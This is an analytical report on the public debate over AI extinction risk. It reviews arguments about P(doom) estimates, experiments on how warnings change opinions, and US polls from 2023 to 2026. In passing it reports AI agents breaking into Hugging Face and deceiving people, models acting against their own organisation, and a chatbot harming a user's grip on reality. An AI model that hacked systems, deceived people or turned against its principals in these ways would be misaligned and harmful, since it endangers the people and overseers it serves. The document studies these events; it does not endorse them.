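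Refusing to give a number puts a speaker at a disadvantage in most formats, because lists of P(doom) figures leave out people who object to such lists. This was plain after Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10% in September. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of making up a number. Both had to print Hubinger's number to dispute it, and neither offered a rival number that other writers could repeat. Shendruk also made the estimate sound more urgent by describing it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, when Hubinger had said within the next decade.

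### Sceptics do get airtime

Sceptics can still make their case in public. They seldom appear on specialist AI safety podcasts, but other shows readily invite them. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is a full-length interview in which Kaplan explains what he thinks the rogue agents did and didn't show and where he sees real risks. Several outlets published rebuttals, some of them long, within ten days of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

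But most of those pieces were replies. Marcus wrote because he had seen Anderson Cooper looking worried on television, and Shendruk wrote because of one post. Anyone who replies has to repeat someone else's claim for part of the time. Jordan didn't entirely blame journalists for covering Coxon, and asked how anyone could avoid writing about him when every other journalist was.

People from AI companies have had ample access to hearings, as the Senate's witness lists for 2023 and 2024 show. But industry witnesses are not necessarily sceptics, since Sam Altman and Amodei both signed the sentence on extinction. Critics of the industry complain about this access, which did not advance the argument that P(doom) figures are unreliable.

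### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the argument between alarm and enthusiasm about AI. In 2023 she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, with two co-authors, answered the call for a six-month pause by pointing to harm that AI companies were already doing. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Bender warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks, according to The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026).

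People who object to debating extinction have no side to take when the motion is about extinction. The short version of their objection, "it's a distraction", fits into a headline but leaves out who is distracted and from what. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, argued more specifically that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

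Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, cites Europe as evidence that this has already happened. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm their product did, but he argues that AI companies do it by playing up a future harm so that present ones look small. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

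That sequence fits the theory but doesn't show that the warning caused the retreat. The Act still became law in 2024, with rules for current uses such as hiring and extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally mean that advertising a product as lethal is a poor strategy.

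Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of these narratives on the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

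Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

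The table shows how the extinction headlines affected people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
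| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If worry about extinction crowded out other worries, the last three rows should be negative. Five of their six results are positive, and the exception, a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check such results, and the fall did not reappear. The p-value they report implies that the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

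The paper's title is firmer than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the diversion claim, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about biased algorithms. But people can give high ratings to every danger on a list, while a front page or a committee hearing has room for only a few. Kayser-Bril and Bender worry mostly about how journalists and legislators divide their time, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Their participants also read only five headlines, well before the alarm of September 2026.

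In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI. If they meant to change the subject, they did not fully succeed, because the AI measure that House leaders scheduled that month was about data centres. But nobody knows what Congress would have done about present harms if Coxon had kept his job.

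### Is it a sales pitch?

The marketing objection combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. This claim is mainly about motive. Marcus accepts that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere, but thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful anyway. Lennard doesn't think their beliefs matter much, since the talk is convenient either way.

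Writers in the left-wing magazines where this objection is popular no longer agree on it. Jacobin also published Phillips's article, which argues both that AI companies exaggerate and that the danger is real. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in *The Nation*, tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

To show that warnings bring in money, someone would have to separate their effect from the technology's. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time doomers raise the alarm, but those investors were also backing products that were improving fast. Anthropic's IPO, about ten weeks after Coxon's posts, was the largest on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings didn't scare investors off, but the IPO might have gone just as well if nobody had raised the alarm.

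Some evidence counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the days after the alarm began, although other news moves share prices too. LeCun called the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which makes him hard to cite in support of the theory. A better test would be whether investors and customers favour companies whose leaders warn of extinction over similar companies whose leaders don't.

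Motive is harder to establish. Internal messages showing that executives planned the warnings to raise money would support the charge, as would evidence that they are calmer in private. But Coxon said they express more fear in private than in the press. Jordan, who suspects a different motive, told Cerf that calls for a slowdown are "theater" and that once the companies are publicly traded, saving humanity will be a ready-made excuse for missing their targets. If so, their leaders should bring up safety when results are bad, which anyone can check in their quarterly calls with shareholders.

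Researchers who resigned are useful witnesses on whether the warnings are only a way to sell the companies' products, because their old employers no longer pay them. Kokotajlo, Coxon and Alex Turner all kept warning after they left. If the warnings were only marketing, former employees would have little reason to repeat them, let alone to ask lawmakers to restrict those companies.

Jordan says that young people who resign know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous, that they already have their stock options, and that many of them aren't really engineers. This fits Coxon poorly, since he did technical work and, by his own account, left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. He did get attention, but wanting it doesn't explain why Hubinger backed him while still working at Anthropic.

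Jordan's better point is that these researchers come from a world where people discuss superintelligence all the time. Someone can absorb a belief from colleagues, hold it sincerely and give up money for it without having good evidence. The resignations are therefore strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a small community has convinced itself of them without good reason.

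## Which arguments and messages change listeners' minds?

Researchers who test warnings about AI have measured at least three things: how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much AI's dangers worry them, and what they are willing to do about those dangers. A message can do well on one measure and badly on another, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

### An argument about music

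Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young tested arguments for AI risk on the general public. They published the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, posted on the AI Impacts blog on 4 September 2024, two years before the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation. They call their poll "small and scrappy" and say they did not check carefully for errors.

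About 570 Americans took the survey in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

At first the arguments seemed to backfire. Of 40 people who read an argument with counterarguments listed under it, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 80 times. Many of those who lowered their estimate said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

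Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer, and the real arguments raised the mean by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a short argument persuades people at all. It is better evidence that counterarguments matter, though that comparison is between separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups.

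The counterarguments could be short. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes the argument that people who agree about today's world might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. One reply listed under it is that this is true of anything that gives people power, so the argument doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. A reader who sees both, with no answer to the reply, finishes on the sceptic's point. One commenter on the poll suggested adding an answer to each counterargument to see whether the effect would disappear. Nobody has reported trying this, but the effect is a reason to expect the same case to be more persuasive on a podcast without an opponent than in a debate.

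One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI "might threaten humanity". People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates, so they may have been rating whether the text sounded sensible, not whether it supported the conclusion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

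The real arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of hand, such as people with bad aims gaining power, very destructive tools, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with its own goals came next, and these are closer to steps 2 and 3 of the usual case. But the poll divided 500 people among eleven arguments, so about 45 people read each one, and only about nine of them would have raised their estimate. Another poll could easily rank the arguments differently.

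The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace and Young because people who worry about AI use it constantly. A commenter offered a good explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, but participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who started at 24% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate, so the appeal may have persuaded people and still reduced their estimates.

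The way people entered their answers also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. Initial estimates were much lower among those who clicked buttons for ranges. Young suspects that buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. The buttons may also have helped produce the median, because Grace and Young converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into 11%.

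### Longer warnings

People who spend more time with a warning seem to change their views more, but the studies showing this have weaknesses. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group saw a news article or a video about AI and extinction. The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos were more effective than articles.

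That increase is about five times the one Grace and Young found, and about the same as the one at Harvard after an hour with Nate Soares. The Harvard audience was already far more worried, so the similar increases don't show that an article works as well as an hour's conversation. The Existential Risk Observatory also had no comparison group. Its participants answered a question about extinction, saw a warning about it, and answered again, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

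Readers of the results disagreed about why a CNN clip had done especially well. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another credited the writer James Barrat's smooth delivery. Because both men appear in the clip, the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned 900 Americans to read one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long, and kept only the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. One packet, which they named Doomsday, combined extracts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic study of AI models that act against their own organisation. They expected it to have an effect partly because an experiment by Palm and colleagues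 (*Science Communication*, 2025) had found signs that articles stressing AI's risks can change how people see AI.

After reading the Doomsday packet, 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change versus no change. The factor was about 147,000 for society and 37 for testing. A shift almost certainly happened, but these figures don't measure its size.

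The test was inconclusive on fear of losing control, the outcome closest to AI catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Beforehand, people rated their agreement with fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they rated much stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but least among people who had read the warnings.

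| What people read | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Neutral articles on language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| The same articles, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Neutral articles on recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| The same articles, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |

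Readers were randomly assigned to articles, so the useful comparison is between groups. On a five-point scale, readers of the warnings ended about 0.2 points above readers of the neutral articles on language models, despite starting at nearly the same level. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, which would not show this difference. Their result on safety testing is also weaker because, again, the statements before and after reading were different. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most reliable.

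The other four packets tested the effect of describing AI systems as if they were people, which critics of the AI companies often complain about. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. In a single sitting, an article's content mattered far more, though people may still absorb such language over years of reading.

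Pictures also seem to matter little. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, but images of menacing film robots had no effect. Video is not always better than text, either. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations rather than AI risk, an AI-generated video and long texts moved people more than a short summary did, but the video did no better than plain long text. This suggests that the advantage of a documentary or podcast may come from how much detail it can include.

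None of these experiments used a podcast. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a video trial that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June, has a design that would suit one. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology replaces workers, how it makes them more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. They would then record people's opinions and whether they signed up for training, which would measure behavior as well as stated views. But the trial is about jobs, and its registration lists no results.

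### Last out of six

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most quoted evidence against talking about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

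The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four of the messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person. Having to choose stops people from rating everything highly and gives a clear ranking.

But a ranking can't show whether any of the messages works. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 20. The extinction message would probably lose a forced choice between the two, even though it would get some people to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find out what would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants didn't have to do either, and none gave a probability of extinction before or after the test.

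The paper's summary also overstates its results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. With only three messages per theme, one that performs badly can greatly lower the average. A message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, one way AI might cause a catastrophe, did moderately well, so people seem to have been put off more by the abstract idea of extinction than by the prospect of mass death.

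Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they are choosing a campaign strategy. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who could be mobilised over AI. They want to start with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure on politicians to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

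Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why it should be hard to persuade people about extinction: people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and take little notice of dangers unconnected to their own lives. Research in other fields supports each of these effects, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. Eleven months later, Coxon's posts about everybody dying reached an enormous audience. That shows the subject can get attention, though the theory predicts that people will notice such a message and then dismiss it.

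In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message may therefore not be the one that gets people to call their representative.

### From conjecture to a real case

By the following summer campaigners had a concrete example of AI agents out of control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in late July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so that researchers can see which passages they like. The opinion research firm played its scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The version it recommends has four parts:

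1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the attack on Hugging Face, including the agents' deception.
3. **Future problems:** people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using it to control others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. **Remedies:** government tests, compulsory reports of incidents, a kill switch, tighter export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

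The July version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of, and reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Many people were horrified. Some brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the new script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

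This fits the poor result for expert opinion in 2024, although the reasons may differ. Participants in that poll could trust the experts and still lower their estimates, whereas the conservatives apparently didn't trust the executives. It also helps explain why the attack came up so often at the Senate hearing in September. Still, the attack is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people, the idea that *Terminator* brings to mind.

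Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and adding the admission about science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious doesn't report testing the same material in a different order, so there is no reason yet to credit the order itself.

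Engagious doesn't name who paid for the research. It calls the case for regulation "pro-safety" and the optimistic case "opposition", which suggests a client in favour of regulation. It also reports that the optimistic script was full of weak arguments, such as the one about AI as an infinitely patient tutor. Since Engagious used that script as the opposition, the research is weak evidence of how a good advocate for the industry would have done.

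### Does it matter who says it?

None of these studies tested whether the messenger matters in arguments about AI catastrophe, which would require giving different people the same words under different names. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) instead compared different messages with the names removed, showing nearly 6,200 Americans quotations from five public figures. Among the voters in the sample, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment", while 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation.

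The pope's sentence would be hard for anyone to reject, and none of the five quotations was about extinction, so the survey shows that Americans like caution better than enthusiasm. Removing the speakers' names kept party loyalty out of the answers, but it also means the survey can't show whether Americans would listen to a pope about AI. Toscano and Stone wrote the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

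Campaign groups have begun to pay others to deliver their message. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Longtime viewers may well trust a science presenter more than the head of an AI company, but the view count doesn't show whether the episode changed anyone's mind.

### Regulation without belief in catastrophe

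The message that raises people's estimates of the risk isn't necessarily the one that wins their support for a law. In the July round, before the script made catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives, participants supported all six remedies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures. Some liberals in August doubted that government could enforce them.

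Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy per cent supported them if an AI persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. In the messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, those about children easily beat those about existential risk. In Toscano and Stone's survey, loss of control did as well as harm to a child, perhaps because the scenario was just as concrete and because people judged each case on its own instead of choosing between them.

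This also resolves most of the apparent conflict between the studies. People who saw the Existential Risk Observatory's articles and videos could raise their estimate of the likelihood of extinction by seven points and still pick the message about jobs in a forced choice. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction made AI seem more dangerous, but participants still rated present harms as more likely.

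The audience also matters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, argues that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and leaves people feeling powerless. Yet it concedes that a three-person team at ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Parliamentarians have the power to act, so the same opening gives them something to do.

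Reading a text in an online survey is a poor substitute for most of the formats in which people encounter this argument. Survey readers can't ask questions, as the audience at Harvard could, and they have no history with the author. They also answer within minutes, and none of these studies retested them weeks later to see how much of the effect remained. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. At that rate, the increase it measured would shrink to between three and four points.

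How strongly people must believe in AI catastrophe before they support a policy depends on what they would have to give up. People who have never thought about extinction may readily support compulsory incident reports, which require no sacrifice from them. Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever benefits such a system might bring. Worries about jobs or chatbots are unlikely to persuade many people to accept that loss unless they also think the danger of extinction is real.

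## What do opinion polls show about belief in AI catastrophe?

Unlike message tests, which measure how a text affects its readers, opinion polls measure the views of a whole country. Their results seem at first to contradict one another. In one 2026 poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another poll, 27% of voters said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

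These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the polls, like the message tests, ask about different things: concern, how likely people think catastrophe is, and support for policies. A few polls also measure salience, or how high people rank AI as an issue.

The same person can seem worried or unworried about AI catastrophe depending on what a poll asks. Suppose a farmer puts the chance of extinction at 2%. She may be very concerned, because 2% is a lot when her grandchildren's lives are at stake. She may want strict safety laws and still vote based on the price of diesel. She would appear worried in a poll about concern, doubtful in a poll about likelihood, and indifferent in a poll about salience.

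### One question, asked for three years

The longest record comes from YouGov, which polls people who have signed up to take surveys online. On 3 April, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, the figure was 43%.

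The share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov found it back at 43% in June 2025. YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll that ran from 31 March to 2 April.

The dip in 2024 was probably real. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. If the 2024 poll's margin was similar, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5.4 points between the two, and the actual gap was 9 points. The polls don't show why concern fell or recovered.

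But the difference between 45% and 46% is too small to show a change in opinion. About as many Americans were concerned after three years of podcasts, debates and hearings as at the start. The share who were very concerned also barely changed, from 19% in April 2023 to 18% that November and 18% in April 2026.

Warnings may still have alarmed some people while everyday use of chatbots reassured others, and the two shifts could have cancelled out, as they may have in the Toronto vote. The surveys also differed, because in 2026 the question came after others about AI and deadly force, lost jobs and content that encourages self-harm, which may have made people gloomier.

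People who are more familiar with AI seem to be more worried about it. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. In an earlier poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make people worry, or people who already follow the subject may be more likely to use it.

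### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI catastrophe again after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

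Those three groups add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But 26 of those 63 percentage points come from people who called the risk moderate, and who may not be afraid of it.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

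CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A loss of control would involve AI acting on its own, but "harm" also covers events far smaller than a catastrophe.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is the most useful of the autumn polls because it separates two sources of danger. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked what concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

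The economist Noah Smith fears a mass murderer with an obedient AI. Someone can share that fear without accepting step 2 or step 3 of the case for catastrophe, so the 73% can't be taken as agreement with Coxon.

Still, the question made people choose, so the 52% who chose misuse include anyone who fears rogue agents only slightly less. This is how most Americans can worry about AI acting by itself, as CBS News found, while a majority worry more about people misusing it.

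### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

In 2023, concern about AI ending humanity was about equally common among liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. In 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

If a quarter of American adults are liberals, a 19-point rise in concern among them would add almost 5 points to the national total, yet that total was about the same in April 2026 as in 2023. Either other people had become less concerned or much of the liberal rise came after April, and a comparison of two years can't show which.

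Other polls also show a partisan divide, though its size varies. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That question was about AI's risks in general, so worries about jobs or data centres may account for part of the gap.

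By contrast, an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. But the study covered 16 different worries, and the overall score could hide a political split on one of them.

The divide may exist because people take cues from politicians. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which gives his supporters a reason to discount them and his opponents a reason to believe them. None of these polls tested this explanation, and opinion on AI hasn't simply followed party lines. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that between early spring and summer, opposition to new local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

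### Likely, but not a top issue

The 27% and 6% figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, also reports that 25% of voters called extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

That leaves only about 2% of voters who did both. Among the 27% who thought AI would probably end humanity, roughly one in 14 ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 among the other 73%. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether people treated AI as a political priority.

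People can care about AI catastrophe and still leave it off a list with only two places. Someone struggling to pay for rent and medicine may put AI third. Some may think that no election will affect the outcome, or expect extinction long after they are dead. Others, like Ross Douthat, may be alarmed for a couple of hours and then get on with the day.

The Argument's staff suspect that a crisis would change the ranking, and they compare AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison is reasonable, though the magazine's poll can't test it. The poll also came before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so AI's salience may have risen since.

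Polls that let people rate each goal separately give a very different impression. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults surveyed by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the goal that senators and AI companies often raise at hearings. Ratings like these show little about which goal people would put first.

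The British press was also full of apocalyptic warnings during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked. The American poll asked people to rank political issues, so its 6% isn't directly comparable with Britain's 18%, but extinction didn't dominate people's thinking in either country.

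### How the wording moves the result

Polls that ask "How concerned are you?" can't measure how many people believe an AI catastrophe is coming, because concern mixes at least three things: how likely an event seems, how bad it would be, and how much a person dwells on it. Most parents are concerned about a house fire, though few expect one. Someone who was certain that AI would end humanity in a thousand years might truthfully answer "not very concerned".

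Small changes in the question also affect the results. YouGov's figure was 45% in April 2026, when it asked about AI that "will" end the human race. Quinnipiac's was 73% in September, when it asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which they might do without ending it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could easily be concerned about Quinnipiac's scenario but not YouGov's.

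The pollsters also handled uncertainty differently. In the YouGov poll, 18% of respondents said they weren't sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Even if everyone who was unsure in the YouGov poll had been concerned, its total would have been 63%, 10 points below Quinnipiac's. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, from differences in how the pollsters reached people, or from a change of opinion between April and September.

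Polls that ask directly about likelihood are less ambiguous, but their results still vary. The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while a Yahoo and YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% of adults thought it was likely to destroy humanity. The polls surveyed different groups, and "destroy humanity" can suggest the ruin of civilisation as well as the death of everyone.

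People also use "likely" loosely. In YouGov's poll on nine causes of extinction, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion.

Since 70% and 62% add up to 132%, at least 32% of people must have called both nuclear weapons and an act of God somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so these people can't have meant that each was more likely than not, unless they thought both could be involved in the same event. They probably meant something closer to "I can imagine it", and the 44% for AI should be read the same way.

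Americans pick other dangers more often than AI as likely causes of human extinction. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

A vaguer question can produce less concern than a specific one. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% when it asked about AI, although AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it fits the pattern among AI researchers, who gave a higher median probability of extinction when the question named a mechanism.

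Answers to policy questions depend just as much on how the question is asked. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Campaigners for and against a pause could each cite one of these polls as evidence of public support.

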